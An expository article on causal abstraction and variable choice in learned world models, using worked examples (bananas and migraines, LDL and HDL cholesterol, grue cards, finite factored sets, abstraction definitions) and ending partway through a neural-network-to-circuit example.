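# Causal abstraction and the choice of variables in learned world models

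## Causal models, variables and what a learned world model is

Causal abstraction is a relation between a coarse and a fine causal description of the same system. The coarse description is an abstraction of the fine one when matching changes have matching effects in both. For example, temperature and pressure describe a gas coarsely, while the positions and speeds of its molecules describe it finely. Heating the gas should raise the pressure by the same amount in both descriptions. The idea came from the study of causal models in statistics, philosophy and computer science, and researchers now apply it to neural networks as well. They can read every number inside a network and still lack a description that a person could use, so a coarse description they can trust is worth having.

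Many trained networks carry some model of their surroundings, and any such model divides the surroundings into variables at some level of detail. A household robot might have a single variable for a cup's position, or separate ones for the cup and the coffee in it. The choice of variables determines which causal relations the robot can represent. Without a variable for the coffee, it cannot represent how tilting the cup affects the coffee. Knowing a system's variables could therefore help an observer predict what the system will do in untested situations.

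### Variables, parents and rules

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value, or its probabilities, from its direct causes, called its parents. The model's graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its parents, and most of the theory assumes that the arrows never form a loop.

A small example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Cheryl sometimes runs short of potassium (K = 1). On those days she is likely to grab a banana on her way to work (B = 1), and she is also likely to get a migraine (M = 1). She cannot feel the shortage, and bananas have no effect on her migraines. The graph is B ← K → M. The shortage occurs on 20% of days. Cheryl eats a banana with probability 0.9 on a shortage day and 0.1 on any other day, and the same two numbers hold for migraines. Since B and M each depend only on K, the probability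 of any combination is a product of three rules:

P(K, B, M) = P(K) × P(B | K) × P(M | K)

Suppose a colleague sees Cheryl eating a banana. Days with both a shortage and a banana make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all days, and days with a banana but no shortage make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. About 69% of banana days are therefore shortage days, and the probability of a migraine given a banana, P(M = 1 | B = 1), is about 0.65. On days without a banana it is about 0.12.

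Now suppose that the colleague hands Cheryl a banana every morning and makes sure she eats it. This is an intervention, which Judea Pearl writes as do(B = 1). It sets B and leaves the other rules unchanged. The factor P(B | K) drops out of the product, the shortage still occurs on 20% of days, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Taking the banana away, do(B = 0), also gives 0.26. P(M = 1 | B = 1) and P(M = 1 | do(B = 1)) come from the same model but differ by a factor of two and a half, because a banana is evidence about Cheryl's potassium only if she picked it up herself.

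Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the model had a variable for a craving between the shortage and the banana, K would no longer be a parent of B. Models also omit conditions that modelers assume are constant. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gas grill by its knob, igniter and flame, and leaves out the oxygen that the flame needs. The choice of variables can even change the causal conclusions a model supports.

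### Policy, utility and regret

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, based on what the agent has observed. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Regret is how much lower a policy's expected utility is than that of the best policy.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Cheryl gains 1 unit of utility from a banana and loses 20 from a migraine. Her two options look very different depending on which probabilities she uses.

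| | Eats a banana | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of migraine, from observation | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Expected utility, from observation | −12 | −2.4 |
| Probability of migraine, under intervention | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Expected utility, under intervention | −4.2 | −5.2 |

A policy based on the observed frequencies would have Cheryl abstain. If her choice is an intervention, she gives up a banana by abstaining and prevents nothing, so the policy has a regret of 1. The observed frequencies describe her past exactly, and more data of the same kind would not reduce the regret.

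### Distribution shift as an intervention

The hard intervention do(B = 1) sets B to 1 and cuts it off from its parents. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines a soft intervention as one that replaces a variable's rule with another, which may keep the old parents or bring in new ones as long as no loop results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more narrowly, for influences that leave the existing arrows in place, such as a regular cash payment to people on parole, whose income still depends on their jobs and savings. The broader sense is more useful for trained systems because changes in an environment often change which variables depend on which.

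One cannot always tell whether a soft intervention is admissible without already knowing the graph. For example, making X depend on Y creates a loop if Y already depends on X. Richens and Everitt therefore work mainly with local interventions, which apply a fixed function to the value the variable would otherwise have had. Examples include shifting an object in an image by ten pixels and changing every yes to a no. A hard intervention is a local intervention whose function always returns the same value.

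A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which a system was trained or observed and those in which it acts. Many shifts are interventions on the environment that replace one or more of its rules and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose Cheryl starts taking a supplement that cuts her shortage days from 20% to 5%. Only the rule for K has changed, but the probability of a migraine given a banana falls from 0.65 to about 0.36. A forecaster who had learned only the old frequency would still predict 0.65, while someone with the causal model could change one number and recompute the rest.

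Richens and Everitt proved in this setting that an agent with low regret across enough shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their examples of shifts that fit this setting include noise in the inputs and changes to how an environment moves from one state to the next. Selection bias does not fit naturally. If Cheryl's doctor hears only about the days when she calls in sick, the doctor's records are skewed, but the rules that govern her life are unchanged. Adding new variables is also hard to express as an intervention on the old ones. A change in the agent's goal is a different kind of shift, since it alters the utility and not the environment's rules.

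### Predictors, representations and causal models

A learned world model is whatever in a trained system encodes how its environment behaves, including what the system's actions would bring about. Researchers use the term much more loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that it has been applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A policy selects actions and a world model provides information about their consequences, but a single network can do both, and a policy may contain a world model that nobody designed.

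Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, argue that the term "world model" is used for three different things. Their example is a robot that pushes a red block and a blue block around a table. A predictor gives the likely next camera image. A representation compresses the image into usable variables, such as the position of each block and whether the two are touching. A causal model adds the mechanisms by which these variables affect one another, so it can be used to work out what would happen if the robot moved the red block somewhere it would not have gone by itself. Having one of these does not guarantee having the next. Kori and Russo give the example of Dreamer, which learns compact internal states and uses them to plan across many tasks, though these states need not correspond to any causal variable.

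Conditioning a prediction on an action does not make it causal either. A network trained on a log of states and actions learns how often each outcome followed each action. According to Kori and Russo, these frequencies equal the effects of do(action) if the logged actions were random, or if nothing outside the recorded state influenced both the action and the outcome. (They also require that every relevant action has some chance of occurring in each state, and that the logged actions are the same ones the agent would later perform.) Cheryl's diary meets neither condition, because potassium affects both bananas and migraines but isn't recorded. Recording potassium would solve the problem, since bananas and migraines are unrelated among days with the same potassium level. So whether a system correctly predicts the effects of its own actions can depend on which variables it has.

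Experiments with simulated planets show that a model can predict orbits accurately without the variables a physicist would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million sequences of orbital positions. Its predictions on new orbits had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its outputs. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

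A later experiment suggests that this result need not mean the network had learned no physics. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a simplified version of the task, varying how many past positions each network could use. They tested which quantities a linear function could read off the network's internal activity. With 100 past positions, it could read the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, ended up with Kepler's variables in the first case and Newton's in the second. The ellipse version also predicted better over long stretches, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

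Choosing by accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore have selected the network with the less causal variables. An ellipse describes the path of an undisturbed planet, but working out the effect of a push requires the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network with the force variables would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Their method can show that a quantity is readable from a network, but this doesn't establish that the network uses it. The score of 0.9 for the "wrong" variables also means that neither network had only one set of variables.

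In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) try to make it testable whether a network has learned a world model. They observe that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be odd to say the table models the game. Their definition requires a simple function from the network's internal activity to a simplified state of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's place on a floor plan. To count as learned, the state must not be just as easy to read from the raw input. To count as causal, it must also determine some aspect of the output, as the position on the floor plan would determine where the vacuum cleaner goes next. The definition leaves out the effects of actions, so a network could meet all of these conditions by representing the present state well, without representing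 how its own actions would change it.

### The system's model and the observer's model

Studying such a network involves two different causal models. The network's world model describes the environment, while an observer's causal model describes the computation inside the network. The two are easy to confuse because both have variables, arrows and interventions.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, built a case in which both are simple enough to write down. Their training data is shuffled triplets of symbols. Each triplet comes from a parent variable X, which is plus or minus with equal probability, and two children, Y₁ and Y₂, which each match X with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The graph is Y₁ ← X → Y₂, the same shape as Cheryl's. It describes the process that produced the data, and a network's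 world model would have to capture it.

The model of the network has quite different variables. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers of 4,051 parameters each and traced the steps from input to prediction. Each symbol becomes a vector, and an attention step averages the vectors of the symbols seen so far. The average's component along one direction works as a belief about the parent, towards plus, towards minus, or towards neither if the two children disagree. A final rescaling step strengthens the belief when two children agree. To test this account, they pushed the network's internal state along the belief direction. The predictions for the parent and the unseen child both moved, in close to the proportion Bayes's rule requires.

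Forcing the first child to be plus in the data gives no information about the parent, so the second child remains equally likely to be plus or minus. Pushing the belief towards plus inside the network, however, changes the prediction for both children. These results are consistent because the interventions act on different things, but someone who confused them might conclude that one child causes the other.

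A chain, Y₁ → X → Y₂, can produce exactly the same triplets as the common cause, and Mohammadpour and Franke accept that their experiment cannot recover the parent's precise causal role. In Kori and Russo's terms, the networks have a good representation of the parent, but the experiment does not show that they have learned the causal arrows between the variables.

An observer can also model a network much more coarsely. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats a language model as a causal model over tokens, the pieces of text that it reads and writes. Each output token depends on the input tokens, the preceding output token and a random number. This causal model leaves out everything between input and output, so an observer can intervene only on the text and the random numbers. That may be enough to learn how a change of wording affects the answer, but it doesn't help to find out what the network keeps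 track of.

Nobody can give the observer of a large system a complete list of variables for either model. The observer has to work out which variables the system uses, and at what granularity. Several lists may fit, so the observer then has to judge whether any of them is real, meaning that there are reasons beyond the observer's convenience to consider it the right one. The observer also has to determine what those variables predict about the system's actions, especially after a distribution shift, when its past behaviour may be a poor guide.

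## How the choice of variables changes a causal model

Two causal models can fit the same data equally well and still lead to opposite recommendations because they use different variables. Cholesterol is the standard example. Doctors once measured it as a single quantity and believed that high levels caused heart attacks. Researchers later found that one of its two main components, LDL, promotes heart disease, while the other, HDL, protects against it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use this case to show that an instruction such as "set total cholesterol to this level" may not describe a single intervention.

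### Total cholesterol

Suppose that a person's risk score is 2 × LDL − HDL, and that LDL and HDL are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1. An agent that tracks only the total can still predict risk by fitting a straight line. The slope of the line is the covariance of risk with the total, divided by the variance of the total:

(2 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (3 + 1) = 1.25

On average, then, a person whose total is 10 units higher has 12.5 units more risk. This is true of the population, but it's a poor way to predict how risk changes if someone raises the total by 10 units.

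| Way of raising the total by 10 | Change in risk predicted from the total | Actual change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| LDL up by 10 | +12.5 | +20 |
| HDL up by 10 | +12.5 | −10 |
| LDL up by 7.5, HDL up by 2.5 | +12.5 | +12.5 |

The last row shows where the slope comes from. LDL varies more than HDL, so when one person's total is 10 higher than another's, LDL accounts for 7.5 of the difference on average. The slope correctly predicts the effect of an intervention only if the intervention changes LDL and HDL in this proportion.

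Suppose that a drug raises HDL by 10 and does nothing else. The agent that tracks total cholesterol expects more risk and rejects the drug, while an agent that tracks LDL and HDL separately expects the risk to fall by 10 and accepts it. If utility is the negative of risk, rejecting the drug has a regret of 10. As with Cheryl's bananas, more data of the same kind would not reduce this regret.

The slope can also change when the distribution shifts. In a population where the variances are swapped, 1 for LDL and 3 for HDL, it becomes (2 − 3) / 4 = −0.25, so a higher total now goes with lower risk, even though cholesterol affects the heart exactly as before. The finer agent can keep its rule for risk, but the coarser one has to learn a new slope.

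Spirtes and Scheines work with a version in which LDL and HDL are each high or low. Total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is then 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. Given their figures for how common each level is, about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, compared with 48% of the whole population. But setting someone's total to medium gives a probability of either 0.8 or 0.1, depending on whether LDL or HDL ends up high.

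A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If everyone in the treatment group takes the same drug, the trial produces one number, perhaps 10%, and its results don't show that another drug could reach the same total and produce 80%. Spirtes and Scheines think it would be honest to report the whole range, put probabilities on the different methods, or say "can't tell", but misleading to give a single number without a warning.

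A coarse variable, however, isn't always ambiguous. In another of their examples, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 for both kinds of medium total cholesterol, so every way of setting the total to medium has the same effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes a second disease, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting the total to medium therefore has a definite effect on heart disease but not on the second disease. Whether total cholesterol is a good variable depends on which effect one is studying.

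### Recoding without losing information

Unlike adding LDL and HDL together, a recoding loses no information, but it can still change the causal model. For example, each card in a large deck might be printed with a 0 or a 1 in blue or green ink. X is the digit, and Z is 1 if the ink is green and 0 if it is blue. The digit is 1 on 30% of the cards, and the ink is green on 10%, independently of the digit.

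*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) uses a symbol of this kind to illustrate two concepts borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Let Y be 1 for grue cards and 0 for bleen ones. Y is then X XOR Z, which equals 1 exactly when X and Z differ. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so the pair (X, Y) carries the same information as the pair (X, Z).

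The graph for (X, Z) has no arrow, because the digit and the ink are independent. For (X, Y) the graph is X → Y, because changing the digit while leaving the ink alone changes the probability that the card is grue. Only 10% of the 0s are grue, since 10% are green, but 90% of the 1s are grue, since 90% are blue.

Under both codings, do(X = 1) makes 90% of the cards grue, but the codings differ in which other interventions count as simple. In the pair (X, Y), do(Y = 1) makes every card grue and leaves the digits unchanged. To do this, a printer would have to look at each digit and print the 0s in green and the 1s in blue. In the pair (X, Z), the same change replaces the rule for the ink with Z = 1 − X. This makes Z depend on X, which it did not before, and raises the share of green cards from 10% to 70%. Conversely, printing every card in green is the hard intervention do(Z = 1) in the pair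 (X, Z), but in the pair (X, Y) it is a soft intervention that replaces the rule for Y with Y = 1 − X.

If a model contains only Y, "make every card grue" is ambiguous in the same way as "set the total to medium". It could mean changing only the ink, which leaves 1s on 30% of the cards, or changing only the digits, which puts 1s on 90% of them. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes gives an XOR example of this kind and argues that its symmetry leaves no natural way to choose between the two readings.

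One might reply that the digit and the ink are obviously the right variables. Spirtes considers a version of this argument for two particles in different places. One can describe them by their positions, P₁ and P₂, or by the mixtures C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. Changing C without changing D would require moving both particles at once by coordinated amounts, and no signal could travel between them fast enough to do this reliably. That seems to favour the positions. But Spirtes doubts that the argument extends to psychology, biology or economics, where variables such as inflation and GDP do not occupy separate places. One drug might change LDL alone, while another changes the total and leaves the difference between LDL and HDL as it was. Which coding makes an action simple therefore depends on how the action works, and people often don't know this in advance. (Whether good variables are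 real in some deeper sense is a further dispute.)

### Signs of a poor choice

Ambiguous interventions are the most direct sign that a model has the wrong variables, but they are hard to notice if everyone intervenes the same way. Other signs can appear in the model's structure or in the data.

Variables in a causal model can overlap by definition, as when a model includes LDL, HDL and total cholesterol, which is their sum. To find the direct effect of one variable, a researcher changes it and keeps the others fixed, but the total can't change while LDL and HDL both stay the same. Dong (2022) points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that fixing only LDL doesn't help, because changing the total then just means changing HDL. So the question of what effect the total has beyond its parts has no answer. Such overlaps can also arise by accident, for example when a dataset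 measures the same thing twice. Spirtes and Scheines note that these cases sometimes show up as perfect correlations.

**Failures of screening-off.** Most causal inference relies on the causal Markov condition, under which only a variable's effects can provide further information about it once the values of its parents are known. The condition assumes that the model omits no common causes. In the first example from Spirtes and Scheines, HDL also causes the second disease. Among people with medium total cholesterol, heart disease occurs in about 36% of those who have the second disease and 77% of those who don't. If total cholesterol were the only relevant cause, the second disease would make no difference. The remaining dependence suggests that the total is a mixture, although an omitted common cause could produce the same pattern.

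Screening-off can fail after a recoding even if the model omits nothing. If the positions of Spirtes's two particles are independent and have the same variance, the mixtures C and D have a correlation of 0.8. Neither mixture affects the other, and the positions don't cause the mixtures, because C and D only redescribe the positions. Spirtes shows that recoding can also complicate the graph, turning a system with a single arrow, A → B, into one in which C and D each depend on the other.

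These failures can mislead algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. In the example from Spirtes and Scheines, LDL causes a third disease, which is unrelated to the second one, and both diseases are correlated with total cholesterol. A standard algorithm infers from this pattern that total cholesterol is an effect and not a cause, so changing it would affect neither disease. In fact, raising the total by raising HDL increases the probability of the second disease from 0.2 to 0.9. If the algorithm allows for ambiguous interventions, it returns "can't tell" instead of predicting no effect. Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, also find that ill-defined variables can lead standard search methods to false conclusions. They propose detecting such variables by splitting the data into statistically independent components.

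Data can sometimes support a coarse variable too. If the two ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol carry the same risk of heart disease, total cholesterol screens off heart disease from the other two diseases. Spirtes and Scheines show that an algorithm can use this pattern to infer the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, even when it allows for the possibility that the effect is ambiguous. They had no general method that was both reliable and informative in all such cases.

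**Disjunctive variables.** A variable can also cause problems if it joins unrelated conditions with an "or". *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism* (Hoffmann-Kolss, 2023) gives the example of a person who is allergic to apples and sometimes has headaches. To test whether the headaches cause her rashes, a researcher gives her a painkiller. A proper intervention must not be correlated with any other cause of the rash. The problem arises with a variable that is 1 if she eats apples or takes no painkiller, and 0 otherwise. If she has taken a painkiller and then eats an apple, the variable changes from 0 to 1 and she gets a rash, so it counts as a cause of the rash. It is also correlated with taking the painkiller because of how it is defined. The painkiller is therefore not a proper intervention, and someone could construct a similar variable to disqualify any other intervention. It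 would follow that headaches cannot cause rashes, whatever the facts about her body.

Ignoring correlations that come from definitions makes matters worse. Suppose she has a headache and has had neither apples nor a painkiller, so the disjunctive variable is 1. To test the effect of the headache, the researcher gives her a painkiller and must hold the other variables fixed. The disjunctive variable stays at 1 only if she also eats an apple, which gives her a rash. The test then wrongly suggests that curing her headache caused the rash.

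Hoffmann-Kolss proposes excluding variables that combine conditions with very different causal powers (capacities to bring things about). This still allows some variables that contain "or". For example, "apples or apple products" is a useful variable for explaining an allergic reaction, because both contain the substances that cause it. The proposal seems sensible, but applying it requires already knowing something about what causes what.

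### Working rules and well-defined interventions

In 2016 the philosopher James Woodward proposed a set of criteria for choosing variables. They are working rules, and a set of variables may meet some of them better than others:

- Setting a variable should have an unambiguous effect on the others. Total cholesterol fails this test for heart disease in the first example.
- It should be possible to set each variable to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. LDL, HDL and their total fail this together, though LDL and HDL pass.
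- The relations between the variables should remain stable when circumstances change. The slope of 1.25 did not.
- The graph should satisfy screening-off and have few arrows. This favours the digit and the ink over the digit and grue.
- Causes should be fairly specific to their effects, and it helps if people can measure and manipulate the variables in practice.

Woodward's criteria are for causal explanation, and someone with another goal might reasonably choose other variables. An insurer that only wants to predict heart disease from a blood test may do fairly well with total cholesterol, as long as the population stays the same. But when the goal is causal explanation, Woodward thinks that facts about the system determine which variables serve it best.

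The requirement of unambiguous effects is the most disputed. Dong's account of a well-defined intervention has two conditions. First, the variable must have a determinate effect on the outcome under ideal interventions, which cut it off from its other causes, affect the outcome only through it, and are independent of the outcome's other causes. Second, researchers must be able to work out this effect, directly or indirectly, from the intervention they actually have. An ideal intervention need not be feasible. For example, nobody can double the distance to the moon, but Newton's theory implies that doing so would have a definite effect on the tides.

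Dong uses these conditions to distinguish interventions with side effects from variables that are themselves ambiguous. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman had argued that obesity is a poor causal variable because reducing it through exercise would lower mortality more than reducing it through diet. Dong replies that exercise also affects health independently of weight, so the two results could differ even if obesity itself has a single, determinate effect. Researchers who knew the separate effect of exercise could subtract it. Subtraction would not help with total cholesterol, because its effect is ambiguous even under ideal interventions. The remedy in that case is to replace the total with LDL and HDL.

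Sometimes the ambiguity comes from a dispute about what a variable means, as in Dong's example of race. Some people think race consists partly of genes or ancestry, while others think it is a social category that includes a person's upbringing. Each view implies a different intervention, and data about effects cannot settle which one is meant. Dong concludes that researchers should avoid using race as a cause unless they can make the concept more precise. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi had argued the opposite, using an imaginary society in which two racial groups are identical in education, experience and every other possible cause of wages, but one earns less, so race must be the cause. Dong replies that race in such a simplified society may no longer be what people want to study in a real one.

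The statistician Paul Holland took a stricter view, holding that only treatments that could be assigned in an experiment can be causes. Dong considers this too restrictive because it rules out attributes such as mass and chemical composition, which often have well-defined effects. Judea Pearl is more permissive and accepts both obesity and race as causes, but Dong thinks he underestimates how much the two cases differ.

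Coarse variables can be preferable to finer ones because they cover more cases, are easier to measure and make models simpler. Biodiversity is a coarse variable, and its effect on an ecosystem's stability depends on how the species interact, so two habitats with equal diversity may respond differently to an increase. Dong suggests that biodiversity can still serve as a cause if researchers compare habitats with similar interactions. Their conclusions would then apply to fewer habitats.

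### Finite factored sets

All these criteria evaluate variables that somebody has already proposed. Garrabrant instead tries to infer which variables are basic and which derive from them, starting with only a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

The cards have four possible outcomes, which are blue 0, green 0, blue 1 and green 1. A partition divides the outcomes into groups that do not overlap, and it serves as a variable. The digit is the partition that groups the two 0s together and the two 1s together. A factorisation is a set of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that choosing one group from each partition always leaves exactly one outcome. Digit and ink form a factorisation because a digit and an ink colour together pick out one outcome. So do digit and grue, and ink and grue. The only other factorisation has a single partition that puts each outcome in its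 own group. A set of four outcomes therefore has four factorisations. Garrabrant counts 1,681 for a set of eight and about 182 billion for a set of sixteen.

A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorisations. The history of a variable, written h, is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are digit and ink, the history of the digit contains only the digit, while the history of grue contains both. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. One variable is strictly before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

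Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent of one another. An observer sees only one distribution, so they must assume that any independence in it isn't a numerical coincidence.

On this assumption, the cards' frequencies are enough to infer an order. The digit X and the ink Z are independent, so their histories have nothing in common. X can be worked out from Y and Z, so every factor in its history must be in the history of Y or of Z:

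h(X) ⊆ h(Y) ∪ h(Z), and h(X) ∩ h(Z) = ∅, so h(X) ⊆ h(Y)

The same argument with X and Z swapped gives h(Z) ⊆ h(Y). Since the ink varies, h(Z) contains at least one factor, which belongs to h(Y) but not to h(X). The digit is therefore strictly before grue, and so is the ink. The proof holds for every factored set that fits these facts, including those with factors that the four outcomes do not reveal.

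A standard method given only X and Y would find them correlated but could not determine whether X causes Y, Y causes X or something else causes both. Checking whether X is independent of Z, which is X XOR Y, provides the extra information. The conclusion depends on the frequencies, not on which words sound natural. If a machine chose the digit and grue independently and then computed the ink from them, the same reasoning would generally make grue basic and ink derived.

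Here, "before" means depending on fewer of the basic factors. The order is not chronological, since a card does not become grue later than it gets its digit and ink. Garrabrant notes that the result can also be read as describing which concepts are more primitive. If one variable's history is a subset of another's, neither variable need cause the other.

The method also fails in some very simple cases. Suppose that half of the cards have a 1, while 10% are still green. Half of the blue cards and half of the green ones are then grue, so the ink is independent of grue as well as of the digit. Repeating the proof would put the digit before grue and grue before the digit, which is impossible, so no factored set fits these facts. Garrabrant calls the case where all four outcomes are equally likely a major obstacle. The main results cover only finite sets, and it isn't clear how to define the basic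 notions for infinite ones. Garrabrant also didn't know whether a computer could always decide if a given order follows from a given list of independence facts.

In this framework, the question of what would happen if a variable were different has a definite answer when the variable's value fixes the value of every factor in its history. The digit and the ink meet this condition if they are the factors. Grue does not, because knowing that a card is grue doesn't determine its digit or its ink. If LDL and HDL are the factors, total cholesterol doesn't meet it either, because two combinations of LDL and HDL can give a medium total. Garrabrant also defines a weaker condition, which requires only that the variable screen off its history from whatever one cares about. Total cholesterol meets this condition for heart disease when both combinations carry the same risk, but not when the risks are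 0.8 and 0.1.

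## Checking that a coarse causal model agrees with a finer one

Total cholesterol can be a safe variable for one disease and a misleading one for another, so anyone who proposes a coarse causal model has to check it against every intervention they want it to cover. The usual check compares it with a finer model of the same system:

1. Write down the fine model, L, and the coarse model, H.
2. Define a state map, τ (tau), that turns a complete setting of L's variables into a setting of H's variables.
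3. List the allowed interventions on L, and define an intervention map, ω (omega), that pairs each of them with an intervention on H.
4. For every allowed intervention i, test whether τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L_i is the fine model after the intervention i has replaced one or more of its rules, and H_ω(i) is the coarse model after the matching intervention. Run computes the value of every variable, starting with those that have no parents. On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the fine model, run it, and convert the result into coarse terms. On the right side, we convert the intervention first and then run the coarse model with it. If the models involve chance, the two sides must give the same probabilities.

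Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of 99 people voting on a proposition. The campaign can air either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. The fine model has a variable for each advertisement, each vote and the total. The coarse model has the advertisements, the number of yes votes in each group, and the winner. τ adds up the votes, and ω leaves interventions on the advertisements unchanged.

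Making voter 3 vote yes has no counterpart in the coarse model, because the group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33. The coarse model passes only if the list of allowed interventions leaves this one out. The list is therefore part of the claim that the two models agree, and a coarse model that passes for one list may fail for a longer one.

### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

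In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues called a coarse model that passes this test an exact transformation of the fine one. They required ω to match every intervention on the coarse model with at least one on the fine model, so that it can be carried out. The map must also preserve order. For example, removing one light bulb is part of removing two, so the coarse counterpart of the first action must be part of the counterpart of the second. This lets someone intervene, and then intervene further, while reasoning only in coarse terms. Exact transformations can also be chained, so one can check a very coarse model against an intermediate one.

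A coarse model that uses averages can pass the test. Suppose a firm spends X₁ and X₂ on two advertisements, and sales in two towns are Y₁ = 3X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₁ + 3X₂, plus some random variation. Each unit of spending on either advertisement adds 4 to total sales, so average sales are 4 times average spending, plus the average random variation, however the firm divides its budget. If one advertisement worked better than the other, the same average spending could produce different average sales, the same problem as with total cholesterol.

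Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too permissive and propose a series of stricter definitions. An exact transformation has to hold for only one set of probabilities for the background conditions. Suppose the fine model of a heater assigns cold days a probability of zero. A coarse model could then be completely wrong about cold days and still pass. A *uniform transformation* excludes this case because it must hold for every set of probabilities.

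A *τ-abstraction* adds two requirements. First, τ must map at least one fine state to each coarse state. Otherwise, τ could map every fine state to a single coarse one. Beckers and Halpern use such a map to show that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Second, τ determines ω, so the modeler can no longer choose ω freely. A fine intervention matches a coarse one only if τ maps the states allowed by the fine intervention to exactly the states allowed by the coarse one.

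The second requirement excludes some odd pairings of interventions. Suppose the second lamp copies the first in one model, and the two lamps are independent in another. The copying model allows only interventions that set the first lamp, and the independent model allows only interventions that set both lamps to the same value. If ω pairs these interventions, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though only one has an arrow between the lamps. In a τ-abstraction, setting only the first lamp in one model must correspond to setting only the first lamp in the other, and the models then give different results for the second lamp.

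A *strong abstraction* must work for every intervention on the coarse model, and for every intervention on the fine model that has a coarse counterpart. This excludes some useful models. For example, the fine model might describe an object by its mass, velocity and height, and the coarse one by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so the coarse counterpart of that intervention is doing nothing. But changing the mass of a moving object changes its energy, so the energy model is not a strong abstraction. It is still a τ-abstraction if the only interventions allowed, apart from doing nothing, set mass, velocity and height together.

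The strictest definition, *constructive abstraction*, requires a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable has its own, non-overlapping cluster of fine variables. Some fine variables may belong to no cluster, and the coarse model drops them. The energy example fails this definition too, because mass contributes to both kinds of energy. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, though they think the weaker notions suit some applications better.

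They also conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture needs some such conditions. That paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes compose, to unify several definitions. It defines an abstraction as a family of maps that give the same result whether applied before or after a causal mechanism. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) takes a similar approach and describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigmatic kind. These formulations make the definitions easier to compare, but someone with a particular pair of models still has to check the same equation.

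### A neural network and a three-gate circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply the definition to a small neural network. The task, which comes from psychology, is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both.

The coarse model is a circuit, M, with inputs A₁ to A₄ and three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ:

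B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂), B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄), C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

The fine model is a network of thirteen units: four inputs, two hidden rows of four, and an output. Each unit after the inputs takes a weighted sum and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. The first hidden row computes ReLU(X₁ − X₂), ReLU(X₂ − X₁), ReLU(X₃ − X₄) and ReLU(X₄ − X₃). Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the last two. In an ordinary run, p is the size of the difference between X₁ and X₂, and q is the size of the difference between X₃ and X₄. The second hidden row computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit gives these four the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so that

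Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The state map keeps the inputs as they are. The first two hidden units stand for B₁, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not, and the next two stand for B₂ in the same way. C is 1 if Y is 0, and 0 if Y is positive. The second hidden row has no counterpart in the circuit. With inputs of 0 and 1, there are four cases:

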